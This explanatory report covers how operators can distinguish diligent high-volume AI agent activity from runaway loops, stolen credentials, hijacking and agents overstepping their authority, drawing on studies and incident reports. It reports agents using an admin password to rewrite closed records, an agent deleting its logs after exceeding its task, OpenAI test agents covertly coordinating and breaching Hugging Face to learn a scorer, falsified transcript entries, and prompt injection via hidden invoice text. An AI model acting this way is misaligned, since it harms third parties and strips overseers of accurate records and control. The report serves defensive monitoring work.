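# Telling diligent high-volume AI agent activity apart from runaway loops and compromise

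## Why busy, stuck and hijacked agents look alike

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, analyse data, answer customers and maintain computer systems, often for hours with nobody watching. Thousands of requests to databases, websites and other programs can come from an agent doing its job, an agent that keeps repeating a failed step, or an intruder who has taken control of an agent or copied its passwords. People who run agents or the services they call want to stop the last two without interrupting the first. The volume of requests is the easiest thing to measure, but it can be the same in all three cases.

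### The agent cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to read a file or search the web. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the request until the agent stops.

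A chatbot normally answers one question with one reply, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out, but one request to an agent sets off a long series of model and tool calls. The basic cycle doesn't determine how long that series will be. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

Most runs are much shorter. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined two weeks of traffic on a large commercial platform for agents, a total of 11.7 million model requests. The median task took two requests, but the busiest 5% of sessions (a session is a conversation that can hold several tasks) produced 56.1% of the requests. Agent traffic normally includes a few very heavy sessions, so a heavy session is weak evidence of trouble. The time of day is also weak evidence, because automated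 triggers started more than a third of the tasks, and those tasks arrived more evenly around the clock than the ones people started.

Retries push the count up further. Software that calls a service over a network will usually try again after certain failures without consulting the model, so the agent's own history might contain a single failed tool call where the service received many requests. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supplies a software library that makes up to three attempts at each request by default. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, makes up to six when a model provider rejects a call for exceeding a rate limit. The attempts multiply if several layers of software retry. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of three layers that make four attempts each, so that one user action can produce 64 attempts on the database.

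An agent can also hand parts of its task to other agents, each with its own cycle. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) treats everything a sub-agent does as part of one tool call by its parent, so a short list of top-level calls can hide a lot of activity. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 agents in parallel. They went through nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and produced a compiler that can build the Linux operating system. Another team of agents, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generated about six billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in just under two weeks while writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it finished.

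Token use also rises steeply in a healthy long run, because Codex resends the whole history with every request. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total data sent. Providers limit the computation by reusing work already done on the earlier part of the text. When the history grows too long, Codex makes another request to replace it with a condensed version. Token use rises in a similar way in failing runs, because error messages pile up in the history. Yuan and colleagues ran agents on five sets of test tasks and found that failed runs usually contained more text than successful ones. Exceptions included one setup that, on a set of demanding programming tasks, averaged 82,200 tokens when it succeeded and 72,300 when it failed.

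### One night, 4,000 requests

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices against the records in an online accounting service. An employee starts it at nine in the evening. By six the next morning, the service has received 4,000 requests under the wholesaler's account, about one every eight seconds. That pace is unremarkable. Zheng and colleagues measured a median of 8.29 seconds between the starts of successive model requests when agents worked through tool calls on their own. Any of four things could have happened overnight.

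Perhaps the wholesaler had a backlog of 3,700 invoices. The agent looked up every one, and looked up 300 of them again because the amounts disagreed. By morning it had matched most of them and listed the rest for a person to check. This is diligent activity, meaning high-volume work that advances the task its owner set, within the authority given. Real runs reach this size. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, announcing its model Kimi K2.6, describes a run of more than 4,000 tool calls over 12 hours, in which the agent made a small language model run about thirteen times faster on a Mac. The company picked that run to advertise its product, so it shows that such runs exist but not how often they go well.

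Or perhaps the agent processed 310 invoices and then reached one whose date the accounting service rejected. It sent a correction, received an error, reworded the correction slightly and sent it again, and has now done this 3,690 times. This is a runaway loop, meaning repeated costly action that no longer advances the task and that no effective limit will stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a way out of a loop from a bound on it. The wholesaler's agent has a way out, since it will stop when the model produces a final message, but the model may never produce one. A cap of 200 calls would be a bound, and so an effective limit, because it applies whatever the model produces.

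Yuan and colleagues recorded something close to this. Google's Gemma model, with its reasoning mode switched off, tried to edit files 2,757 times across a set of data-analysis tasks, and 95.4% of those attempts failed. Its longest run on those tasks lasted 786 turns (a turn is one pass through the cycle). A tool-call limit low enough to stop that run would have cut off Kimi's productive run long before it finished.

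A hijacking could produce the same total. If one invoice contains text, invisible to a human reader, that tells any agent reading it to fetch suppliers' bank details and send them to an outside address, the agent might obey and make 4,000 look-ups. Compromise means that an outsider controls the agent or its credentials (the passwords and keys that give it access) through theft, malicious software or planted instructions. A thief with a copy of the agent's key could send the same 4,000 requests from an ordinary program, without using the agent.

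In the last version, nobody outside has interfered. The agent's account lets it read last year's invoices but not correct them. It finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, logs in with it, and spends the night rewriting records that the wholesaler's accountants had closed. The invoices now match. This is overreach, in which an agent that no outsider controls exceeds its authority while pursuing its own task.

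These categories depend on whether the work is advancing, who is in control, and what the owner permitted, not on the amount of activity. They can also overlap, since a hijacked agent can get stuck. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts harmful agents by the intentions of whoever deployed them. It classes both a misconfigured agent and an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction as causing "unintentional harm". That grouping is sensible for assigning blame but less useful for deciding what to switch off, because stopping the agent ends a runaway loop, while a thief with a copied key can continue using it.

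### What each observer can see

The accounting service's staff can see how fast requests arrive, which account and network address they come from, and what each one asks for. They could probably pick out the stuck run, since 3,690 of its requests ended in an error. They would have more trouble telling the diligent run from the hijacked one, because both are long series of valid look-ups made with a valid key. The administrator's password is also valid, and the staff do not know what task the wholesaler set.

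An unfamiliar network address is weak evidence of a thief working from elsewhere. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, notes that several users or companies may share one address, and that addresses change. The accounting service at least has an account to look up. A public website often has none because, as Cloudflare also notes, web clients are unauthenticated by default. Such sites have long tried to admit helpful bots and block malicious ones. Lee observes in *The age of agents* that agents have blurred this distinction, now that individual users as well as bot owners direct bots. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. That company has a full record of the traffic but cannot trace it to the account behind the agent.

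The model provider has nearly the opposite view. According to Chocron and colleagues, it can log every prompt and reply, with the time and the account, but cannot observe the agent's tools, surroundings or actions in the outside world. The harness normally feeds tool results back into the next prompt, so the provider may well hold the invoice with the hidden instruction, the endlessly repeated error and the administrator's password. But it cannot check any of this against events, and it does not know whether the wholesaler had approved the use of that password. It also may not have kept the text. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that some cloud providers agree to keep no logs for certain customers, although automatic checks for abuse still run. And if a thief used the copied key from an ordinary program, there would be no prompts to log.

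The agent's operator, here the wholesaler, is the only party that knows what the task was and what the agent had permission to do. It can also keep the full history of the run, but someone has to read all 4,000 steps, and by six nobody has. Even that history can leave things out. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AgentSight* that monitoring inside an agent's software records the commands the agent issues but can miss what those commands go on to do. An entry showing that a script ran successfully could refer to a script that analyses data or one that steals it. Sub-agents add to the problem, because methods for determining when an agent has created one are lacking, as Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024. A thief's requests would not appear in the operator's history at all. Comparing that history with the accounting service's log would expose the discrepancy, but the two logs belong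 to different organisations.

A security team tries to do that kind of joining, and AgentSight, a monitoring system by Zheng, Yu and colleagues, shows how it can work on a single computer. The system intercepts the text passing between agent and model, and separately records programs starting, files opening and network connections at the operating system level. It links the two records by tracing which program started which, looking for actions within a fraction of a second of a model reply, and matching file names and addresses in the reply against those in the action. A second language model then checks the joined record for problems.

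In one test, a web page with a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In another test, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop and its cause. AgentSight's developers set up both cases as demonstrations, and the results do not establish how often the system would raise an alarm over an agent that was merely busy.

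Even complete internal logs don't show what the owner wanted unless somebody wrote it down, and the overreaching run is hard to recognise without knowing that the closed records were off limits. A team may also need evidence that other companies hold. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic.

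### False alarms and missed runaways

Any detection method will make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm is an alert or stop triggered by diligent activity, as when someone halts the agent at invoice 2,000 and the backlog is still there in the morning. A missed runaway is a runaway loop that continues without an alert or that someone catches only after serious damage, so an alarm at six, after 3,690 failed corrections, counts as a miss.

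Imagine a detector that watches 1,000 overnight runs, none of them involving an intruder or an agent exceeding its authority.

| | Timely alarm | No timely alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loops | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Diligent runs | 24 | 956 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which in this table is 16 out of 40, or 40%. Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all runs that are real cases, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Most of the detector's alarms are false even though it wrongly flags only a small fraction of the diligent runs, because diligent runs far outnumber real cases.

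A detector can have high precision and very low recall, or the reverse, and published results often give only one of the two. Hou and colleagues built a tool that looks for unbounded loops in agents' source code before anyone runs them. It raised 74 alerts on 6,549 collections of code, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, for a precision of 91.9%. Recall can't be calculated from these checks because it also depends on how many loops the tool missed.

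## How runaway loops form, and the documented cases

A conventional program that repeats a step usually has a stopping rule that its programmer can check in advance, such as stopping at the end of a list. Many agents have no such rule and continue for as long as the latest text calls for another step. That text can come from a tool, the model or another agent.

### How a loop forms

Tool errors are the simplest case, as with the invoice date that the accounting service kept rejecting. After each rejection, the model is in almost the same position as before, with one more failed attempt in its history. Each correction is a reasonable response to the latest error, but nothing in the cycle counts the corrections.

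The model's own output can keep a loop going even when no tool has failed. Hou and colleagues, whose study of unbounded loops came out in July 2026, found an example in an open-source project called bisheng. One of its functions sends requests to models from Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
repeat:
    send the history to the model
    read the reply, and the reason the reply ended
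    if the reply asks for a web search:
        add the reply and the search request to the history
until the reason is something other than "tool call"
```

The function normally finishes because the model eventually returns an answer instead of another search request. If the model keeps returning search requests, the function keeps running, and each round sends more text than the last. The code sets no limit on the number of rounds or the running time.

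The LiteRAG project has a similar flaw. Its code asks a model for a plan and tries to read it in a fixed format. If the format is wrong, the code discards the error and asks again, without limit. The chipmaker NVIDIA published a virtual assistant that responds to an empty reply by adding the line "Respond with a real output" to the history and calling the model again, also without limit. In both projects the model provider would see only successful requests, because the failure occurs when the agent's own program tries to use the reply. By contrast, the accounting service in the earlier example had a long list of errors to look at.

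Two agents can also get stuck in a loop by replying to each other. One asks for help, the second asks for clarification, and the first treats that question as a new request. Every message is well formed and gets a prompt answer. Each agent might also stay within its own turn limit, because it finishes a short piece of work with each reply.

Because of this last problem, Hou and colleagues ask whether a limit covers the whole repeating path, not just whether the code contains a limit. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most ten turns, and a second agent evaluates it and sends it back for improvement. The turn count restarts with each draft, so if the evaluator never accepts one, the total number of turns is unlimited. Limiting the number of drafts would bound the total.

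The researchers call the general failure an infinite agentic loop, in which a feedback path (a route from a step's result back to the same step) repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow stages without an effective stopping condition. "Infinite" means that the code permits the loop to run forever, though it may end after three rounds every time anyone uses it.

Popular agent frameworks provide limits. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and its documentation warns that switching the limit off may cause an infinite loop. OpenAI's kit for building agents raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. But developers can omit these limits, disable them, or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

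An attacker can also cause a loop deliberately. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot change the code or settings but can send the agent ordinary requests and documents, chosen to keep it retrying. InstaTunnel's *Agentic Resource Exhaustion* (2026) calls this a "denial of wallet" attack because it aims to run up the victim's bill. The attacker needs no password and never directs what the agent does, so the record of the run could look the same as if the loop had begun with a bad invoice.

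### Searching source code for loops

IAL-SCAN, the tool that Hou and colleagues built to find these flaws, reads a project's source code and maps which steps can lead to which others, including connections that a framework makes implicitly. It then searches the map for loops. A loop is a candidate if the tool finds no effective bound on it and it includes either a costly step, such as a model call, or something that keeps growing, such as the history. A language model then reviews the candidates and can remove them but not add any.

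The team searched 6,549 public Python projects containing 33 million lines of code. The map-reading stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 alerts, which the researchers checked by hand. They confirmed 68 flaws in 47 projects.

| What repeats | Confirmed flaws | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
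| Conversation between agents, with no limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Stages of a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation to, or evaluation by, another agent | 5 | 4 |

(A project can appear in more than one row.)

All six false alerts involved a real feedback path with a limit. The tool did not recognise the limit because it was somewhere unexpected, such as in a framework's default setting of three iterations.

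The tool's precision of 91.9% comes from the best of three runs. The map-reading stages produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the language model's choices varied. The second run kept 64 of the 68 confirmed flaws among 73 alerts (about 88% precision), and the third kept 60 among 70 (about 86%). Replacing the language model, GPT-5.5, had a larger effect. The three alternatives kept between 41 and 54 of the flaws.

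The researchers also looked for flaws that IAL-SCAN had missed. They asked the coding agent Codex to search the 264 projects, and separately gave a language model the projects' files one at a time. These searches flagged 239 places that IAL-SCAN had not reported, and the researchers confirmed seven of them as real flaws. IAL-SCAN had therefore found 68 of the 75 known cases, or 91%. This is an upper bound on its recall, because all three methods may have missed other flaws and the comparison left out the 6,285 projects in which IAL-SCAN had found no candidates.

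IAL-SCAN cannot detect some runaway loops. Hou and colleagues exclude cases where the agent makes no progress but nothing in the source code reveals it. The wholesaler's agent runs the same lines of code when it looks up 3,700 different invoices as when it submits one invoice 3,690 times. The difference lies in the data and how the model interprets it, and neither exists until the agent runs. IAL-SCAN also does not flag a project whose loop has a recognised limit, although a limit of several thousand calls would still allow a costly overnight run.

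The study is better evidence about how loops arise than about how often they do. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the researchers confirmed the flaws by inspecting code, and a flawed project may never have looped in use. An operator might also have set a spending limit on the account, which would stop a loop that looks unbounded in the code. The percentage counts projects, while operators need to know the share of runs that go wrong. One project in the collection might have a single user while another handles thousands of requests a day. The collection also leaves out private company software and projects in languages other than Python.

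### An accounting agent that met a null value

Few accounts of actual runaway loops have been published, and most are hard to check. The best-sourced one comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report in which Google's security investigators draw on their own field observations. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news story about the report, takes its headline from the case, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it in more detail.

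A large financial company had an agent resolving discrepancies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent reached a record with a corrupted null value, a field that should have held data but was empty in a way the software could not handle. It called a formatting tool on the record, the tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In less than an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live business transactions. According to Churchill, no attacker was involved.

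The pace is surprisingly fast for an agent that waits for each result before deciding on its next step. At the median pace Zheng and colleagues measured, a single agent would make around 430 requests in an hour, and this one made about 35 times as many. Parallel attempts or software that automatically retried each failed call could explain the difference, but Churchill mentions neither.

The first useful signal was the formatting tool's failure, though a single failed tool call is too common to justify an alarm. The repetition would have become obvious very quickly, since at a steady rate the first minute brought 250 calls and about $830 in charges. Churchill argues that an alert based on spending would have come too late to help, because the episode lasted less than an hour. The account leaves out who noticed the problem and what alerted them. It could have been the disrupted transactions,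 in which case the first people to investigate would have suspected a fault or an intruder in the billing system.

Mandiant's investigators work inside the companies that hire them, so they are in a good position to know what happened. The company is anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check the account. The case is good evidence that one bad record can start a fast and expensive loop, but Mandiant is the only source for the exact cost and number of calls.

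### Tracing the $47,000 loop

Another story appears in many articles about the cost of agents. Four agents were researching market data for users when two of them began asking each other for help and clarification. They continued for 11 days, and the bill came to $47,000.

The articles seem to go back to one person. okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* names the engineer Teja Kusireddy, who described the incident publicly. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* attributes the same events to the company GetOnStack. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* reposts the story in the first person, so a reader could easily mistake it for a second company's loss. The number of agents, the 11 days and the dollar amounts match in all three.

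However, the reported weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 less than the reported total. okodi attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing that the original account did not itemise. That is possible but hard to reconcile with the cost of the much more elaborate system the team built after the incident. ZenML puts that system's infrastructure at around $800 a month before any agents ran.

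The timing is also odd. If the team stopped the 11-day loop at the end of the fourth week, it must have begun during the third. But costs had already risen sevenfold in the second week, so something else must have caused that increase, possibly new users.

Much of the detail in circulation is invented, and some of it is labelled as such. The original account does not name the agents or explain how the exchange began. The retelling by okodi adds an "Analysis Agent" and a "Verification Agent" that keep finding fault with each other's work. It states that the names are illustrative and that the sequence is based on how such systems typically fail, so anyone who repeats the story without those notes presents a guess as a finding.

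The people telling the story also had a commercial interest in it. GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent this kind of failure, and okodi was building a monitoring product for agents. ZenML notes that the original account is promotional and lacks independent validation. It adds that a loop going unnoticed for 11 days suggests poor basic monitoring, whatever else was missing.

If the outline is right, the best signal was the number of messages between the same two agents on the same task, which would have been unusual within hours. But okodi reports that the team was watching sign-ups, completed queries and answer quality. It treated the cost of model calls as a monthly expense, and noticed the problem only when someone read the invoice. Weekly cost would have been a poor signal at first, since a rise from $127 to $891 could also happen when people start using a new product.

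Two agents could plausibly get stuck in this way. Hou and colleagues found 14 conversations between agents that the code would allow to continue indefinitely. The $47,000 case is one uncorroborated example from a company with a commercial interest in it, and it is too weak to support an estimate of a typical loop's cost or duration.

### The agent that rented too many servers

Writers on runaway agents often cite a third case, although a loop was at most part of the problem. Hobbyists run a network called DN42 to practise the technology behind the internet's main connections. In May 2026 an agent using the name JertLinc3522 asked to join DN42 so it could index the network. Lan Tian, a DN42 participant who had no part in running the agent, published an account four days later in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

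The agent's operator had given it a deadline and full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancing. Community members estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have done the job. AWS later reduced the $6,531.30 bill to $1,894.

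The original plan was oversized but not repetitive, so a detector that looks for repetition would not have flagged it. But the agent also applied its set-up template several times, and each time AWS created another copy of the equipment. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the agent did this in response to errors and that the duplicates made up most of the bill. If so, a retry loop multiplied the cost of a bad plan. This account calls for some caution because Cross attributes it to the operator but misidentifies the operator as Lan Tian.

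The evidence is also thin. Kelly, writing on the blog of a company that sells controls for agents, notes that it all comes from Lan Tian's post and the operator's own messages. The agent's original request and the operator's email about the bill are either behind a login or missing from the public archive. Still, this account is more useful than the $47,000 one because Lan Tian quotes the conversations at length and had no evident product to sell.

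This case also gives the clearest picture of who knew what and when. According to InfoQ, AWS's activity log records a server launch within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data. An alert on large server launches could therefore have reached the operator almost immediately, while a budget alert would have depended on the delayed billing data. The operator actually noticed about a day later, after AWS had charged the card.

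Other people had noticed much sooner. DN42's participants discussed the agent in their chat channel on the day it first appeared, and within two hours one of them was worried about what "create an index of the network" might involve. The agent later submitted a proposal describing its planned scan. The participants could see that something was wrong, but they had no access to the AWS account and no obligation to its owner. Lan Tian's post describes how some of them instead tried to waste the agent's outgoing traffic and trap it in a tarpit, a site that generates endless material to keep an automated visitor occupied.

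In July 2026, another agent expanded its work and ran up a larger bill. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Codex agent launched 826 child tasks from one request and used an estimated $78,000 worth of tokens, or about $94 per task. The request was to check a user interface, but the agent went on to work on back-end systems, login procedures and release preparations, and deleted most of its logs. On this account, the agent exceeded its authority but may not have been repeating itself, since the 826 tasks could all have been different. The number of child tasks was the obvious thing to monitor, but there were no alerts. The same journalist made a mistake about DN42, so the details need confirmation from somebody involved.

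### Counts and cost estimates

Several companies have tried to quantify the problem more generally, but some of their figures describe events that never took place. The full title of *The Anatomy of a Wallet Drain*, a post by the spending-control vendor PolicyLayer, refers to a loop that cost $100,000, but the text introduces the event as "hypothetical (but all too common)". InstaTunnel uses assumed prices and speeds to calculate what a looping agent would cost. Such estimates can help an operator choose a spending limit, but they are misleading when another article quotes them as actual losses.

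Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 137 real incidents in which an agent damaged a system, lost money or took unauthorised action, but its figures are inconsistent. The text puts 19 of them under financial harm, a category that includes runaway bills and losses from automated trading, while the chart shows 10. The chart's four categories also add up to 138, not 137.

The most detailed figures come from 15 Research Lab, which describes 156 incidents of excessive cost between July 2025 and January 2026. It attributes 52 of them, a third, to endless retries or loops, with a median cost of $3,200. Another 24 involved cloud equipment nobody had meant to rent, with a median cost of $12,800. The median time to detection across all 156 incidents was 6.3 hours.

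If that last figure is accurate, at least half of the incidents went unnoticed for longer than the entire Mandiant episode lasted. But some of the data came from partner organisations that the lab does not name, so nobody else can check how it chose the incidents or decided on their causes. People tend to report the bills that shock them, so a loop that an operator stopped after two minutes, or one that added $40 to a bill nobody questioned, would probably not be in the collection.

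## Stolen credentials, hijacked agents and agents that exceed their authority

An unexpected bill can also mean that someone else has been using the account. AI companies charge by use, so a thief with a customer's key can send requests at the customer's expense. Other attackers want the data and systems that an agent can reach, and some agents exceed their authority with no attacker involved.

### Two bills for stolen access

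In the early hours of 10 July 2026, Google's AI model Gemini received 1,041,183 requests in 90 minutes, or about 193 a second, through the account of a small Polish taxi dispatch company, according to the company's forum post *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026). At the median pace that Zheng and colleagues measured, about 1,600 agents would have to work at once to send requests that quickly. The company had spent $72 on Gemini in all of June.

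All the requests came from one service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person. The company had created it about 18 months earlier for a trial and then left it unused. About a third of the requests failed, probably because they exceeded Google's rate limits. If so, the speed of the traffic caused the errors, rather than a task going wrong.

Google's automatic systems cut the company's quota, and the traffic stopped at 02:35 UTC. Google's notice arrived at 03:15. The company's staff had been asleep and first acted at 07:31.

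By the company's account, Google's safety team then warned that an outsider might have compromised the project, perhaps to resell access or to train another model on Gemini's replies, but Google's billing review found "no evidence of abuse or unauthorized activity" and rejected the company's claim. The company admits that it first gave Google an inaccurate name for the service account, so the billing reviewers may have searched for the wrong account.

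This is only the company's side of the dispute, and it wants a refund. But its figures are detailed and consistent, and a million sudden overnight requests from an idle login are hard to explain as ordinary work. The login had permission to use only a different Google product, and the company does not know how it could reach Gemini.

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, received a larger bill for far fewer requests. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes more than 60,000 requests overnight and a bill of A$25,672.86, or about US$18,400. Each request cost roughly 30 US cents, compared with just over one cent in the Polish case. If the requests were spread over ten hours, they arrived at fewer than two a second. Fourteen agents could easily generate requests at that rate, and Carlini's compiler project used 16.

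According to Davies, the attacker used the key without ever having a copy of it. Davies had published an app through Google's tools months earlier, and the attacker found its web address and sent requests to it. Google's software added Davies's key to each request, so checking the key or the sender's network address would have found nothing wrong.

Davies had set a budget of A$10, but exceeding it only triggered an alert, which arrived the next morning. By then Google had charged A$10,000 to Davies's credit card, and another A$15,000 followed while Davies was talking to customer support. During the attack, Google also raised the account's spending limit at least tenfold because the spending had passed the threshold for a higher tier. That rule makes sense for a customer whose business is growing, but here it let the attacker spend more. Google appears to have since waived the charge.

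### A hijacked assistant and a borrowed cloud

Mandiant, the source of the accounting agent story, also investigated an attack on a company that sells online software. The attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had tampered with, and installing it let the attacker steal the developer's access tokens for the company's code.

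The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself). It reached about 100 of the company's internal code repositories and stole source code and more credentials. The attacker also planted a harmful package under the company's name, and another employee installed it.

The worm produced nearly all of this activity. The assistant's history might contain just one suggestion to install an unfamiliar package, a kind of suggestion coding assistants make every day. Anyone watching only the assistant's tool calls would therefore have missed the worm. The company's code host was a better place to look, because one developer's access was suddenly spreading to about 100 repositories.

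Mandiant does not report how the company discovered the attack, so it is unclear whether anyone acted on that sign. Mandiant recommends checking every package an AI suggests against an approved list, a measure that does not depend on spotting unusual behaviour.

Another attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a team of new agents there instead of hijacking an agent the victim already used. The attacker made the team from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) made the case public in September, and CyberInsider dates the break-in to the second quarter of the year. According to ITPro, the attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours and obtained thousands of third-party credentials.

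The agents solved their own technical problems as they worked. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, points out that their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's network addresses. Recipients would have seen requests from an established organisation. The victim was better placed to notice the attack, because it could have seen programs it had never set up contacting outside systems for purposes that weren't its own. But it would have needed an up-to-date record of what its cloud account was supposed to be doing.

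Google's analysts had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack system when they published that report. By mid-November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a growing move towards autonomous teams of agents, so cases like this one will probably become more common.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running OpenAI models, and no outsider directed them. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be "highly persistent and diligent".

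METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to OpenAI to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

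The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their results.

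A runaway loop can also start with a task that cannot succeed and a model that keeps trying, but these agents kept changing their approach. Most of their 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, but together the attempts gradually gave them access. The agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders who handled security incidents were still unaware of the board's significance. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue.

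On 4 July, the agents sent so many requests that the software store stopped working, and investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

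The decision on 27 June shows that linking activity to a task does not establish that the task permits it. OpenAI's staff could trace the traffic to a run, and because that run's task was to break into software, an alert about network probing may have been easier to dismiss.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts pointed to the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of agents, but Hugging Face could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about unusual account activity led it to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The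 same incident was therefore a case of agents exceeding their authority at OpenAI and of an outsider using stolen credentials at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's own records of the runs were not completely reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The true number is probably higher, because METR used AI models to search the transcripts and they missed some cases the investigators already knew about. These were small tests, and the false entries were aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but a monitor reading the same records would have seen them too.

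OpenAI has monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic for new kinds of misbehaviour.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

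In each run, a single agent was looking for a hidden flag in a fictional exercise. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list the systems the agent was allowed to attack.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it realised the company had no connection to the exercise.

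Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had false information about their surroundings. In September it took a harsher view. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, it still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

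PyPI's automatic checks removed the harmful package, but the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic discovered the incidents by searching old records. Its first search found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A live monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would have raised about 141 false alarms alongside those six runs.

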